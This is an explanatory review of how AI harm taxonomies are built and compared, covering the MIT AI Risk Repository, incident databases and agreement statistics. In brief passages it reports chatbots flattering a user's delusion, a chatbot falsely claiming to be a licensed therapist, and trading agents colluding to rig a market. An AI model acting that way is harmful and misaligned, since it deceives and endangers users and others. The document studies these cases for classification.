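# Do AI harm taxonomies built by different methods agree?

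## What a harm taxonomy is and what it would mean for two to agree

An AI harm taxonomy is a set of named and defined categories, often in levels, for sorting the harms linked to AI systems. Developers use taxonomies to decide what to test before a release, and people who keep databases of AI failures use them to label cases. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 categories and sub-categories of risk from 74 documents, nearly all of which appeared after 2020.

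People build these lists from very different material, including expert opinion, news reports, chatbot logs and complaints on social media. The more two lists agree, the more a safety team that has tested a system against one knows about the harms on the other, but "agree" can mean several things.

### Risk, hazard, harm and incident

A risk is a possible bad outcome, and a harm is one that has occurred. Safety engineers also use the term hazard for a potential source of harm, and they assess a risk by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies these definitions to AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference between a hazard and a risk with a language model whose output encodes bias against some groups. The biased output is the hazard. Assessing the risk requires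 estimating how severe the resulting harm could be (at the critical end, injuries to several people) and how likely it is.

An incident is a recorded event in which harm occurred or, under some definitions, nearly occurred. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) limit "AI incident" to events that led to actual harm and put near misses under "AI hazard". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that could have caused harm, as does the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and warn that repositories with different definitions may capture different types of events. Two collections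 can therefore differ even before anyone sorts their incidents into categories.

The line between risk and harm is also not always clear. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI, treats fear itself as a setback to the person who feels it. On that view, someone who lies awake worrying that AI will take their job has already suffered a harm, though most incident databases would have no incident to record.

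### One case, four places to file it

Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusion and the user loses a job. The case of Jacob Irwin, a man on the autism spectrum, is similar. According to the AI Incident Database's *Jacob Irwin* page, he was working on a theory of faster-than-light travel, and ChatGPT reportedly answered with affirming, emotionally charged messages. He then had manic episodes and was hospitalized. Futurism adds that he was hospitalized three times and lost his job. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Irwin was suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

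Where does the case go? That depends on the basis of classification, meaning what the categories sort by.

Someone sorting by cause wants to know why it happened. One of the two schemes that Slattery and colleagues built records which entity caused the outcome, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after the system's release. Irwin's case would probably go down as AI, unintentional, after release. (A coder could also defend "other" for the entity, since that label covers outcomes that arise from human and AI together, and the theory was Irwin's own.)

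A classification by system behaviour would put the case under sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The same category would include cases in which a chatbot praised a bad essay and nobody was harmed.

Sorting by consequence puts the case in two categories. Perset and Aranda place harm to mental health under injury to health, and financial harm under harm to property. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) count a harm as an AI harm only if it links directly to the system's behaviour. They would call the psychological damage intangible and the lost income tangible. They also point out that intangible harm can lead to tangible harm, as seems to have happened here.

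Finally, a coder can sort by affected party. Irwin is an individual user and an autistic person, and a broad enough scheme might also include his family.

All four filings are correct, but a coder can make only the ones the record supports. The database's title for the incident mentions ChatGPT's validation of the theory, the user's autism and the hospital stay, but not the job. Someone coding from the title alone would therefore not file the case under lost income, however good their categories were.

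### How builders arrive at their categories

Many researchers build taxonomies using a general procedure that Nickerson and colleagues devised for information systems. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes the steps, though it applies them to a subject quite different from harms. The builder first chooses a "meta-characteristic", the property from which all the others must follow. In a harm taxonomy, this is the basis of classification. The builder then sets conditions for stopping, such as that the latest round produced no new dimension. Finally, the builder drafts the taxonomy and revises it until it meets those conditions.

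Each round can be top-down or bottom-up, which *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work* (2023) calls conceptual-to-empirical and empirical-to-conceptual. Top-down builders take categories from theory or earlier lists and then look for cases that fit. Bottom-up builders start with the cases, group them by what they have in common and name the groups. Strictly speaking, only the bottom-up kind is a "taxonomy" and the top-down kind is a "typology", but writers on AI harm use "taxonomy" for both.

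Whether a taxonomy is built bottom-up or top-down affects what it can contain. A common stopping condition is that every category must have at least one real case in it. Under that rule, a list drawn only from past events cannot include a harm that has never happened, such as a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen. A top-down builder can easily add a category for that harm, though there may never be a case to put in it.

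Most taxonomies are built by a mix of methods. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, drew on more than 1,500 documented incidents and issues, earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and comments from outside experts. Members of the group then labelled the same entries separately, and the group rewrote definitions where the labels differed. Even Rowe and colleagues, who built their categories "entirely bottom-up", first had a language model summarise each post using a codebook (the written definitions that coders follow) that drew partly on earlier categorisations of AI harm. The codebook's headings concern matters such as who was affected and how severely, so the earlier work had some influence, though it may have been slight.

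Four sources of material supply most of the lists:

- Experts, and the literature they have published, supply harms that specialists expect, including some that nobody has suffered yet.
- Incident databases supply events that a journalist, a researcher or a member of the public thought worth reporting.
- Chatbot conversations supply the exchange itself, as in the study of delusional users' chats that Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, described.
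- User reports, such as the 575,000 Reddit posts that Rowe and colleagues analysed, supply harm in the words of people who say they experienced it or fear it.

Irwin's case would look different in a chat log than in a Reddit post. The log would contain every affirming message, but would show the dismissal only if Irwin mentioned it to the chatbot. The post might well open with the dismissal.

### Levels and labels

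Taxonomy builders also choose how detailed to make their categories. Slattery and colleagues sort risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains, Rowe and colleagues use 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and Abercrombie and colleagues use 9 and 69. Two taxonomies may match well at the top level but poorly at the lower one. They can also use the same heading for different harms. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" sometimes means a model leaking its training data and sometimes means freedom from government surveillance. Finer categories would expose this difference, but they make it harder to avoid overlaps and gaps. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether incident categories can avoid both without becoming too coarse to be informative.

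Taxonomies also differ in how many labels they allow per case. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) prompts a language model to put each risk into only one of six areas. Under such a rule, the person coding Irwin's case must choose between the breakdown and the job. Rowe and colleagues allow several labels, so both can be recorded, but the shares no longer have to add up to 100%. Their largest category, general user frustration, covers 45% of posts, partly, they say, because people who describe another harm are usually frustrated too. That 45% is therefore not comparable with a share from a one-label scheme.

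### Three kinds of agreement

Two taxonomies have topic agreement if they cover the same harms. The usual test is a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one to those of the other. In Rowe and colleagues' crosswalk, two researchers marked each of the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository (the list by Slattery and colleagues) as covered, partly covered or not covered by the Reddit taxonomy.

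Boundary agreement is stricter, requiring the two taxonomies to group the same cases together and keep the same cases apart. Proportion agreement means that two sources give each category a similar share of cases.

Any of these can hold without the others. Take six invented cases, sorted once by consequence and once by cause.

| Case | Consequence | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A chatbot invents a frightening diagnosis and the user panics | Psychological harm | Gap in the model's knowledge |
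| 2. A classmate makes a fake nude image of a student | Psychological harm | A person's ill intent |
| 3. A chatbot affirms a delusion and the user breaks down | Psychological harm | Training that rewarded agreement |
| 4. A chatbot invents a tax rule and the user pays a fine | Financial loss | Gap in the model's knowledge |
| 5. A fraudster clones a voice and empties an account | Financial loss | A person's ill intent |
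| 6. A chatbot praises a reckless business plan and the user loses their savings | Financial loss | Training that rewarded agreement |

Sorting the six cases by consequence gives the groups {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. Sorting them by cause gives {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}. Both schemes cover every case, so someone who checked only coverage would miss that they group the cases differently.

The Rand index measures how well the groupings match. It works on pairs of cases and ignores the names of the categories, which makes it suitable for taxonomies that use different words. Six cases make 15 pairs. Let *a* be the number of pairs that both schemes put together and *b* the number that both keep apart:

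$$R = \frac{a + b}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Grouping by consequence puts 6 of the 15 pairs together (every pair among 1, 2 and 3, and every pair among 4, 5 and 6). Grouping by cause puts 3 pairs together (1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6). No pair is together in both schemes, so *a* = 0. The schemes therefore disagree on 9 pairs. Both separate the other 6, so *b* = 6. The Rand index is 6/15, or 0.40.

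A score of 0.40 sounds like modest agreement, but it is worse than chance. Any two schemes with several small groups will keep many pairs apart by accident, and the adjusted Rand index corrects for this. If someone dealt the cases out at random into groups of the same sizes, the schemes would on average put 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 pairs together in common. The formula sets the maximum at the average of the two schemes' own totals, (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5. Then

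$$R_{adj} = \frac{a - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}} = \frac{0 - 1.2}{4.5 - 1.2} \approx -0.36$$

where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the average result of random dealing. Topic agreement is complete here and boundary agreement is below chance.

Equal proportions don't show that two schemes draw the same boundaries either. If we replace the causes with a scheme that sorts the same cases into {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}, each scheme has two categories with half the cases in each. The shares match exactly, but cases 3 and 4 have swapped categories, and the adjusted index is still slightly negative, at about -0.11. Shares can also differ when the definitions are identical. Two teams could apply the same definitions flawlessly, one to newspaper stories and the other to Reddit posts, and get very different shares because the material differs.

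Shares also depend on what counts as one case. The AI Incident Database lists Irwin's case as a separate incident but groups several other users' chatbot delusions under *Incident 1106*. Its rule for "variants" also groups a new case under an earlier one if the causes, harms and system are the same. A thousand similar breakdowns could in principle count as one incident in the database but as a thousand cases in a count of posts.

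### Agreement between two coders

The Rand index compares two sets of categories. A separate matter is whether two people who apply the *same* categories come out with the same answers. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

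Suppose two coders read 100 incident reports and decide whether each involves psychological harm. Both say yes to 15 and both say no to 70. Coder A alone says yes to another 10, and coder B alone to another 5. They agree on 85 reports, so $p_o$ = 0.85. But A says yes 25% of the time and B 20%, so by chance they would both say yes to 5% of reports (0.25 × 0.20) and both say no to 60% (0.75 × 0.80). That makes $p_e$ = 0.65, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

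The correction matters most when a category is rare. If psychological harm turned up in about half the reports, chance agreement would be near 0.50 and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The example also shows that comparing shares can overstate agreement. The coders' totals, 25% and 20%, are close, but they agreed on only 15 of the 30 reports that at least one of them marked as psychological harm.

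Kappa also matters when comparing where two taxonomies draw category boundaries. If two trained people using the same codebook can't agree on where a category ends, a mismatch between two codebooks may come from the coders rather than the categories.

### What agreement or disagreement would tell us

One view is that taxonomies built by different methods will converge, because harms such as deception and loss of privacy are real and anyone who looks carefully will find them. The rival view is that the taxonomies will diverge according to method, because their categories reflect how the builders looked. Abercrombie and colleagues lean towards the second view when they write that existing taxonomies "tend to reflect the goals and biases of their creators".

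If the categories track something real, an expert list and a list from user posts should agree about as well as two expert lists do. If the categories mostly reflect the method used to build the list, the two expert lists should agree better with each other than either does with the list from user posts.

Agreement between taxonomies counts as evidence only if their builders worked independently, and often they didn't. Sidhu and colleagues trace both schemes in the MIT AI Risk Repository to earlier taxonomies by other people. We would expect a taxonomy to resemble the one it was based on, so the resemblance tells us very little about AI.

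Divergence between taxonomies should be interpreted with the same care, because builders with different purposes may be right to differ. An engineer who wants to prevent the next case needs to know the causes, while a compensation fund needs to know the consequences. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes one scheme for harms, another for technical failures and a third that combines domains of risk with causes, all for the same collection of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues think this plurality may be useful, and they contrast it with conflicting legal definitions, which cause friction. For example, the European Union's AI Act gives companies 2, 10 or 15 days to report a serious incident depending on the kind of harm, so moving a case between these categories changes the reporting deadline.

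The six invented cases scored below chance because one taxonomy sorts them by cause and the other by consequence. Someone could use both at once without contradiction. A score of -0.36 between two lists of consequences, written for the same purpose and applied to the same cases, would be much stronger evidence of disagreement.

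## Taxonomies built from expert judgement and published literature

Many AI harm taxonomies are based on reading and expert judgement rather than case files, and the experts are often the paper's own authors. Slattery and colleagues recorded the methods used in the 65 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository as of March 2025. Twenty were narrative reviews, in which an author reads around a subject and summarises it without a fixed search procedure. Seven were systematic reviews, seven drew on consultations with experts, and 25 gave no detailed account of their method. Only eight of the 65 defined "risk".

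Taxonomy builders who describe their procedure tend to search the literature, draft categories, consult outside experts on the draft through interviews or workshops, and revise it until they consider it finished.

### A small case: AI psychotherapy

*A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents* (Steenstra and Bickmore, 2025) aims to list the ways a chatbot acting as a therapist could hurt a patient. The work was partly motivated by the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, including one that falsely presented itself as a licensed therapist.

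The researchers began with the literature on human psychotherapy, where the definition of harm is still disputed. Published estimates of how often therapy has unwanted effects range from 3% to over 50%, depending on how those effects are defined and measured. The researchers drafted a taxonomy from this literature, then interviewed ten practising psychology professionals and one legal professional specialising in healthcare malpractice. These experts discussed risk in human therapy, suggested how an AI therapist might fail, and criticised the draft. The researchers identified six recurring themes in the interviews.

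One theme was how hard it is to tell where harm begins. Therapy can make patients feel worse before they feel better, so distress alone can't count as harm. The experts spoke of "bruises", such as feeling judged, and "cuts", such as worsening symptoms or a rupture with the therapist. They added that some damage appears only later, when the patient broods on the session.

The experts called the draft a "good start" but noticed that it left out trauma and abuse, and they wanted it tied to established clinical tools. In response, Steenstra and Bickmore linked the patient factors to DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, and modelled their risk categories on two existing instruments for recording the side effects of therapy. They also began measuring each factor against the patient's starting point.

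The finished taxonomy has two branches. "Immediate risk" covers danger to the patient, danger to other people, and severe psychological decompensation (a breakdown such as acute psychosis). Each comes with an action plan that includes recommending emergency services and alerting a human supervisor. "Potential risk" covers slower deterioration, in four groups:

- worsening symptoms, new symptoms or unhealthy ways of coping
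- signs that the patient is struggling to cope with the therapy itself
- damage to the relationship with the therapist, including over-dependence
- falling engagement, which may end with the patient quitting

Each group has indicators scored from 1 to 10. A shift of more than one point from the patient's baseline may be a warning, though Steenstra and Bickmore leave empirically grounded thresholds to future work. The groups overlap considerably. For example, rising hopelessness is an indicator in three of the four, so an evaluator who detects it can't tell from that alone which of the three applies.

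The choice of experts probably shaped the result. Nearly all of them were clinicians, and almost every indicator describes a patient's state of mind or behaviour. The interviewees mentioned that therapists can mishandle confidentiality, but the taxonomy has no category for leaks of what a patient said, which would fit poorly in a scheme for scoring how a patient is doing. After the interviews, the taxonomy gained indicators for trauma but not for abuse.

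Who makes the final decisions also matters. In a Delphi study, a more formal way of consulting experts, panel members rate a list anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then rate it again, usually until the answers settle. Steenstra and Bickmore describe no second round of this kind, and they made the final decisions themselves after experts advised them.

### How the MIT team found its documents

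Slattery and colleagues worked on a much larger scale and drew on other people's taxonomies. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that mentioned AI along with a risk, harm or hazard and some kind of framework, taxonomy or review. The search and expert suggestions together produced 17,288 records.

The team screened 7,945 of the 17,288 records and did not read even the abstracts of the other 9,343. They used ASReview, a program that learns from each decision to keep or reject a paper and moves the papers most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped once 50 records in a row had been irrelevant and they had met some other conditions.

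As a check, the team had named four key papers that the search should find. When the screeners were ready to stop, one of these papers was still several thousand places down the queue, which the team attributed to a bug. They switched to a different model, and the missing paper appeared within the first two records. The check caught this problem, but it could only detect missing papers that the team already knew about.

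After reading 91 documents in full, the team kept 43, of which 21 came from the keyword search, 13 from following citations and 9 from expert suggestions. The team kept asking for suggestions by emailing authors whose documents were included, putting a form on the website and raising the matter with people at meetings. By March 2025 they had 44 further recommendations, of which 22 qualified. About two-thirds of the 65 documents therefore came from citations or personal suggestions, not the keyword search.

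Asking authors for recommendations is a sensible way to find papers that a search misses, but they are likely to recommend work they know, which will often resemble their own. All 65 documents in the collection are in English, and 46 have a corresponding author in just four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Germany). The most common affiliation is Google DeepMind, with five documents.

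The team also excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk. That rule would exclude Steenstra and Bickmore's taxonomy and most lists by specialists in medicine, law or education.

Five members of the team then copied each category and subcategory into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording where possible. Each entry in the database is therefore one category or subcategory from one document. If ten documents list privacy, the database has ten entries for it, so the total is not a count of different risks.

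### Best-fit framework synthesis

To sort the entries, the team used best-fit framework synthesis, a method that Carroll and colleagues had developed for reviews of health research. It works like this:

1. Choose the existing scheme that best suits the purpose.
2. Sort a batch of entries into it.
3. Set aside the entries that don't fit, and look for themes among them.
4. Add, rename or rearrange categories to make room for those themes.
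5. Repeat with new entries until the scheme can hold them all.

Starting from an existing scheme is quicker than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme becomes a "lens" through which the team sees everything else.

They did this twice because they had collected two kinds of documents. Some explained how or why AI might become dangerous, while others listed specific hazards and harms. A broad category such as "humans create dangerous AI by mistake" has no obvious place in a list that includes "noisy training data".

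The team started its classification of causes from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy combined two timings, before and after deployment, with four causes to get eight pathways. The four causes were on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, and independently (as when a system improves itself). When three members of the team tried this on a sample of entries, they found "cause" too broad because it seemed to include intent and timing as well, so they replaced it with "actor". A reviewer then objected that AI is sometimes only a tool, and that a gun is not an actor even when someone kills with it, so the team changed "actor" to "entity".

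In the final scheme, coders marked 20% to 30% of entries as "other" on each of entity, intent and timing, because the original description was vague or the risk could fit either category.

For domains, the team started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, which had six areas and 20 subcategories. The team chose it because it was widely cited and unusually comprehensive, and because Weidinger and colleagues had refined it over several papers. An earlier version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), had more citations by March 2025 than anything else in the collection.

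One member of the team coded a first batch of 100 entries. Most of the entries that didn't fit the existing categories concerned the AI system itself, such as technical failures and security weaknesses. The team added a seventh area for system failures and new subcategories, including security, competition between developers and failures of governance. After a second batch of 100, they reworded several labels to cover more than language models. The same person then coded the remaining 577. Comments from the other authors led to one more change, which separated AI that pursues its own goals from AI that merely has dangerous capabilities.

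| Area in Weidinger and colleagues (2022) | MIT domain | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | Hate speech widened to toxic content |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | Attacks on AI systems added |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Loss of a shared reality added |
| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | Weapons and mass harm added |
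| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency added |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Competition and governance failure added |
| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations | New domain |

Six of the seven domains are still recognisably Weidinger's, and the method helps to explain why. An entry forces a change only if there is nowhere to put it. If it fits badly but fits somewhere, the category can stay as it was. Best-fit synthesis is therefore good at finding missing topics and much weaker at testing whether the boundaries are in the right place. (The late split between goals and capabilities is an exception, since those entries already had a home.)

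The MIT AI Risk Repository's domain scheme mixes several bases of classification, and some of its boundaries are rather odd. The repository's page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* limits the subdomain for false information to cases where the AI system spreads it inadvertently. If a person uses AI to spread the same falsehood on purpose, it belongs under malicious actors. Intent separates these two categories, whereas discrimination is a consequence and lack of robustness is a property of the system. Slattery and colleagues accept that the domains overlap, but they put each entry in only the most relevant category, and usually one person made that choice.

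A different starting point could have produced a different list. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which has four types of risk: misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risk. A team that started with this framework could probably have fitted most of the same entries into it, but discrimination might then be classified as a kind of accident or systemic risk rather than as the first of seven domains.

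### Growth, and one new subdomain

Slattery and colleagues reported 777 entries from 43 documents in the first public version, in August 2024. By spring 2025 there were 1,612 entries from 65 documents. The December 2025 update brought the number of documents to 74, and their March 2026 journal article gives 1,725 entries.

The number of entries more than doubled, but the domain scheme grew only from 23 subdomains to 24. This stability is not strong evidence that the scheme's boundaries are correct. The team may have already found the right categories in 2024, but broad categories can also fit almost any new entry.

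The new subdomain is "multi-agent risks", which covers harm from AI systems interacting with one another, even when each is safe on its own. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a client summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, links the addition to recent research on complex interactions between agents. One report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025), seems to have prompted it. The report describes three ways groups of agents can fail and seven risk factors, and the MIT description of the subdomain uses all ten.

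The first failure is miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate. In one example, driving models trained on American and Indian conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all were meant to clear the way. The other two failures are conflict, for instance over shared resources, and collusion, as when trading systems learn to rig a market for profit.

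The team added the subdomain within about two months of Hammond's report, which came out in February 2025. They also seem to have made an exception to their own rules, because the report covers only one category of risk.

A risk's shares of the database's entries and documents indicate little about its importance, and neither share measures how often the harm occurs. Multi-agent risks, the new subdomain, make up 3% of entries, although only five of the 74 documents mention them. Environmental harm makes up 4% of entries, although 38% of documents mention it. An author who divides a topic finely adds more entries than one who treats it under a single heading.

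### What the method is good and bad at

Weidinger and colleagues listed 20 subcategories of risk in 2022 and classed half of them as "anticipated" rather than "observed". One anticipated risk was that people would see chatbots as human-like and come to rely on them in unsafe ways. The Character.AI case that Steenstra and Bickmore describe looks like an example.

One good prediction doesn't show that the rest of the list is right, though. For example, the MIT list includes the welfare of AI systems, which 3% of the documents mention, and it is not clear how anyone would confirm that an AI system could suffer.

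Experts can also list harms that build up slowly, such as AI concentrating power in a few companies or making a profession duller. These harms are hard to record as incidents because they don't happen on a particular date. They are common in the expert literature. In the MIT collection, 77% of documents mention socioeconomic or environmental harm, compared with 47% that mention misinformation.

This method is usually slow to add new harms, despite the quick response to Hammond's report. Someone has to notice a problem and publish a paper about it, and then the curators have to find the paper and code it. The MIT AI Risk Repository team planned in *Repository Updates* (2024) to release an update every quarter of 2025. They released two, in April and December, and the December update added a UK government paper from 2023.

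The December update also added two taxonomies by Li and colleagues (2025), who used 499 publicly reported incidents, and Stanley and Lettie (2024), who used 135 incidents involving chatbots. Some of the taxonomies that the repository collects as expert literature are therefore based on incident reports.

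## Taxonomies built from incident databases

Taxonomy builders use incident databases to create categories and to test categories they already have. The databases contain only events that somebody noticed, wrote about and filed.

### How a mistranslated caption became Incident 72

A Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook translated this as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police who relied on the translation arrested him. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’* took the story from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. The Forward's *Palestinian Arrested After Facebook Translates ‘Good Morning’ As ‘Attack Them’* adds that he was posing next to a bulldozer in the photo, which worried the police because attackers had used bulldozers before, and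 that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post.

A story reaches the AI Incident Database (AIID) only if someone submits it. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 5,866 submissions to the database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to find stories in other languages.

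An editor then decides whether the story describes an alleged harm, or a near harm, to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, the editor doesn't have to establish what happened. Near harm covers cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights without hitting anyone. If the harm hasn't happened yet, the editor can file the story as an "issue" instead.

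The editor also has to decide whether the story describes a new incident or one already in the database. AI Incident Database's *Report 1301* is one of 26 reports under Incident 72, the Facebook case. News outlets copy from one another, as Gizmodo did from Haaretz, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how well established the facts are. Annotators assign the incident to categories only after its reports have been grouped.

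### Three databases and their entry rules

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository are two other large collections that work differently. Abercrombie and colleagues built their taxonomy from the AIAAIC Repository.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm (incident) or plausible future harm (hazard) | A "sudden" public event involving disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
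| Sources | Mostly news, plus academic papers, legal filings and social media posts | News only | News, research, legal and other reports |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| Size | 1,460 incidents in 2026 | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 | Over 1,500 incidents and issues in 2024 |

The sizes of the first two come from Mengesha and colleagues and that of the third from Abercrombie and colleagues.

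The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost fully automatic process. A commercial news service groups articles into events, and about 1,000 events a day mention AI. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The larger model then labels each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If two of three articles describe a danger and one describes an injury, the event counts as a hazard. The OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of new entries a day.

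The monitor also publishes a reason for each label. In OECD's *Pregnant Woman Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty Facial Recognition Match in Detroit* (2023), the reason is that the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, harmed her health and violated her rights.

The OECD monitor has about six times as many incidents as AIID, but some of them are duplicates. The monitor collects articles for only four days after an event, so it is likely to treat later coverage as a new event. A lawsuit filed months after an injury could therefore produce a second entry for it.

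### Sorting incidents by harm

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, spent a year annotating about 100 AIID incidents while it developed its harm framework. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four elements that must all be present:

1. an entity (a person, group, place or thing) that experienced
2. a harm event, which definitely occurred, or a harm issue, which could have occurred, with
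3. a direct link to a consequence of the behaviour of
4. an AI system.

Hoffmann and Frase count a link as direct only if the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour, so a crash caused by brake failure in a car with an AI parking aid would not qualify.

They separate tangible from intangible harm because people agree more readily about the tangible kind. A broken arm is easy to verify, but it is hard to confirm afterwards whether a violent video harmed a child, who may be harmed without crying.

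Two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review, and staff check a random selection again before publication. The charts show results for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition. Applying the definition cuts education from 15 incidents to 6 and health and social work from 15 to 7, but law enforcement only from 16 to 14. Law enforcement may lose fewer incidents because an arrest has a date and a victim, while the effect of a flawed teaching tool is harder to identify.

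### Sorting the same incidents by technical cause

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is meant to help engineers find out why systems fail. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) builds it bottom-up from batches of AIID incidents. Annotators record what the system was for, how it worked and what technical fault led to the harm.

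News stories rarely explain how a system works, so annotators must infer much of it. They start with the system's goal, which is usually obvious, and look up earlier incidents with the same goal. They use the methods and failures in those cases, along with their own expertise, to work out what probably happened. They mark each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable) and attach the passage that supports it. Early mistakes can spread because annotators consult the labels on similar cases.

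The most common known failure in the AI Incident Database's *GMF* taxonomy is generalization failure (68 incidents), in which a system performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. The most common potential failure is a limited dataset (26 incidents), which isn't among the top five known failures. That makes sense, since outsiders can see a system fail but can seldom inspect its training data.

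Pittaras and McGregor use Incident 72 as their worked example. The system's goal is translation, which brings up two earlier cases: Google Translate's gender bias and a Chinese app that translated "Black foreigner" as a racial slur. One report mentions that Facebook had recently switched to neural networks for translation, and another that Arabic is difficult because of its many dialects. The annotators label the methods as a neural network and distributional learning (roughly, learning what words mean from the words around them), and the failures as distributional bias and limited training data.

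CSET's definitions lead to a different classification. The entity is the construction worker, and his arrest is a harm event. The link to the AI is direct, since the police acted on the false translation and would presumably have ignored a post that said "good morning". The arrest would probably count as a violation of civil rights, which CSET treats as intangible even though the arrest itself was observable. To record a tangible harm as well, an annotator would need evidence of something like lost wages.

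Neither taxonomy has an obvious category for the failure to ask an Arabic speaker, which was arguably the easiest mistake to avoid. GMF covers only technical causes, and CSET's harm categories describe what happened to the worker.

Grouping incidents by harm puts the construction worker's case with Woodruff's, because police wrongly arrested them both, but grouping by the AI system's goal puts it with the case of Google Translate stereotyping people, because both systems translate text.

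### Incidents that don't fit the form

Some of the hardest decisions come before any annotator sees a case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes four problems that AIID's editors repeatedly face.

It can be hard to tell when an incident began and ended. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that helped to wrongly accuse thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It isn't clear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to the families ended. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as thousands, and the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists it as one.

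Repeated incidents cause a similar difficulty. One AIID entry covers a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Such reports often lack the details editors need to separate the crashes.

Other harms affect society but have no identifiable victim. YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the election. AIID includes this case, although it's unclear whether any individual viewer suffered harm.

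Finally, some facts are impossible to recover. A company may have lost the relevant logs, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues recommend recording the uncertainty, as GMF does with its "known" and "potential" labels.

Annotators then work from these decisions. Deliberate misuse is also hard to classify under GMF, because a deepfake that fools its audience involves no technical failure. At the time of the study, AIID had more than 750 incidents. Annotators had classified 214 of them under CSET's taxonomy and 188 under GMF.

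### A taxonomy for the general public

Abercrombie and colleagues wanted categories that journalists, campaigners and ordinary citizens could use. Their working group, which more than 25 volunteers joined from June 2023, surveyed about 50 users of the AIAAIC Repository on what they needed. The group chose to classify harms but not causes, so that the taxonomy would not depend on any particular technology.

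Its nine harm types are autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Annotators can choose several harms for one incident and mark each as actual or potential. Some subcategories overlap on purpose. For example, damage to one person's health is a physical harm, while damage to public health is a societal one.

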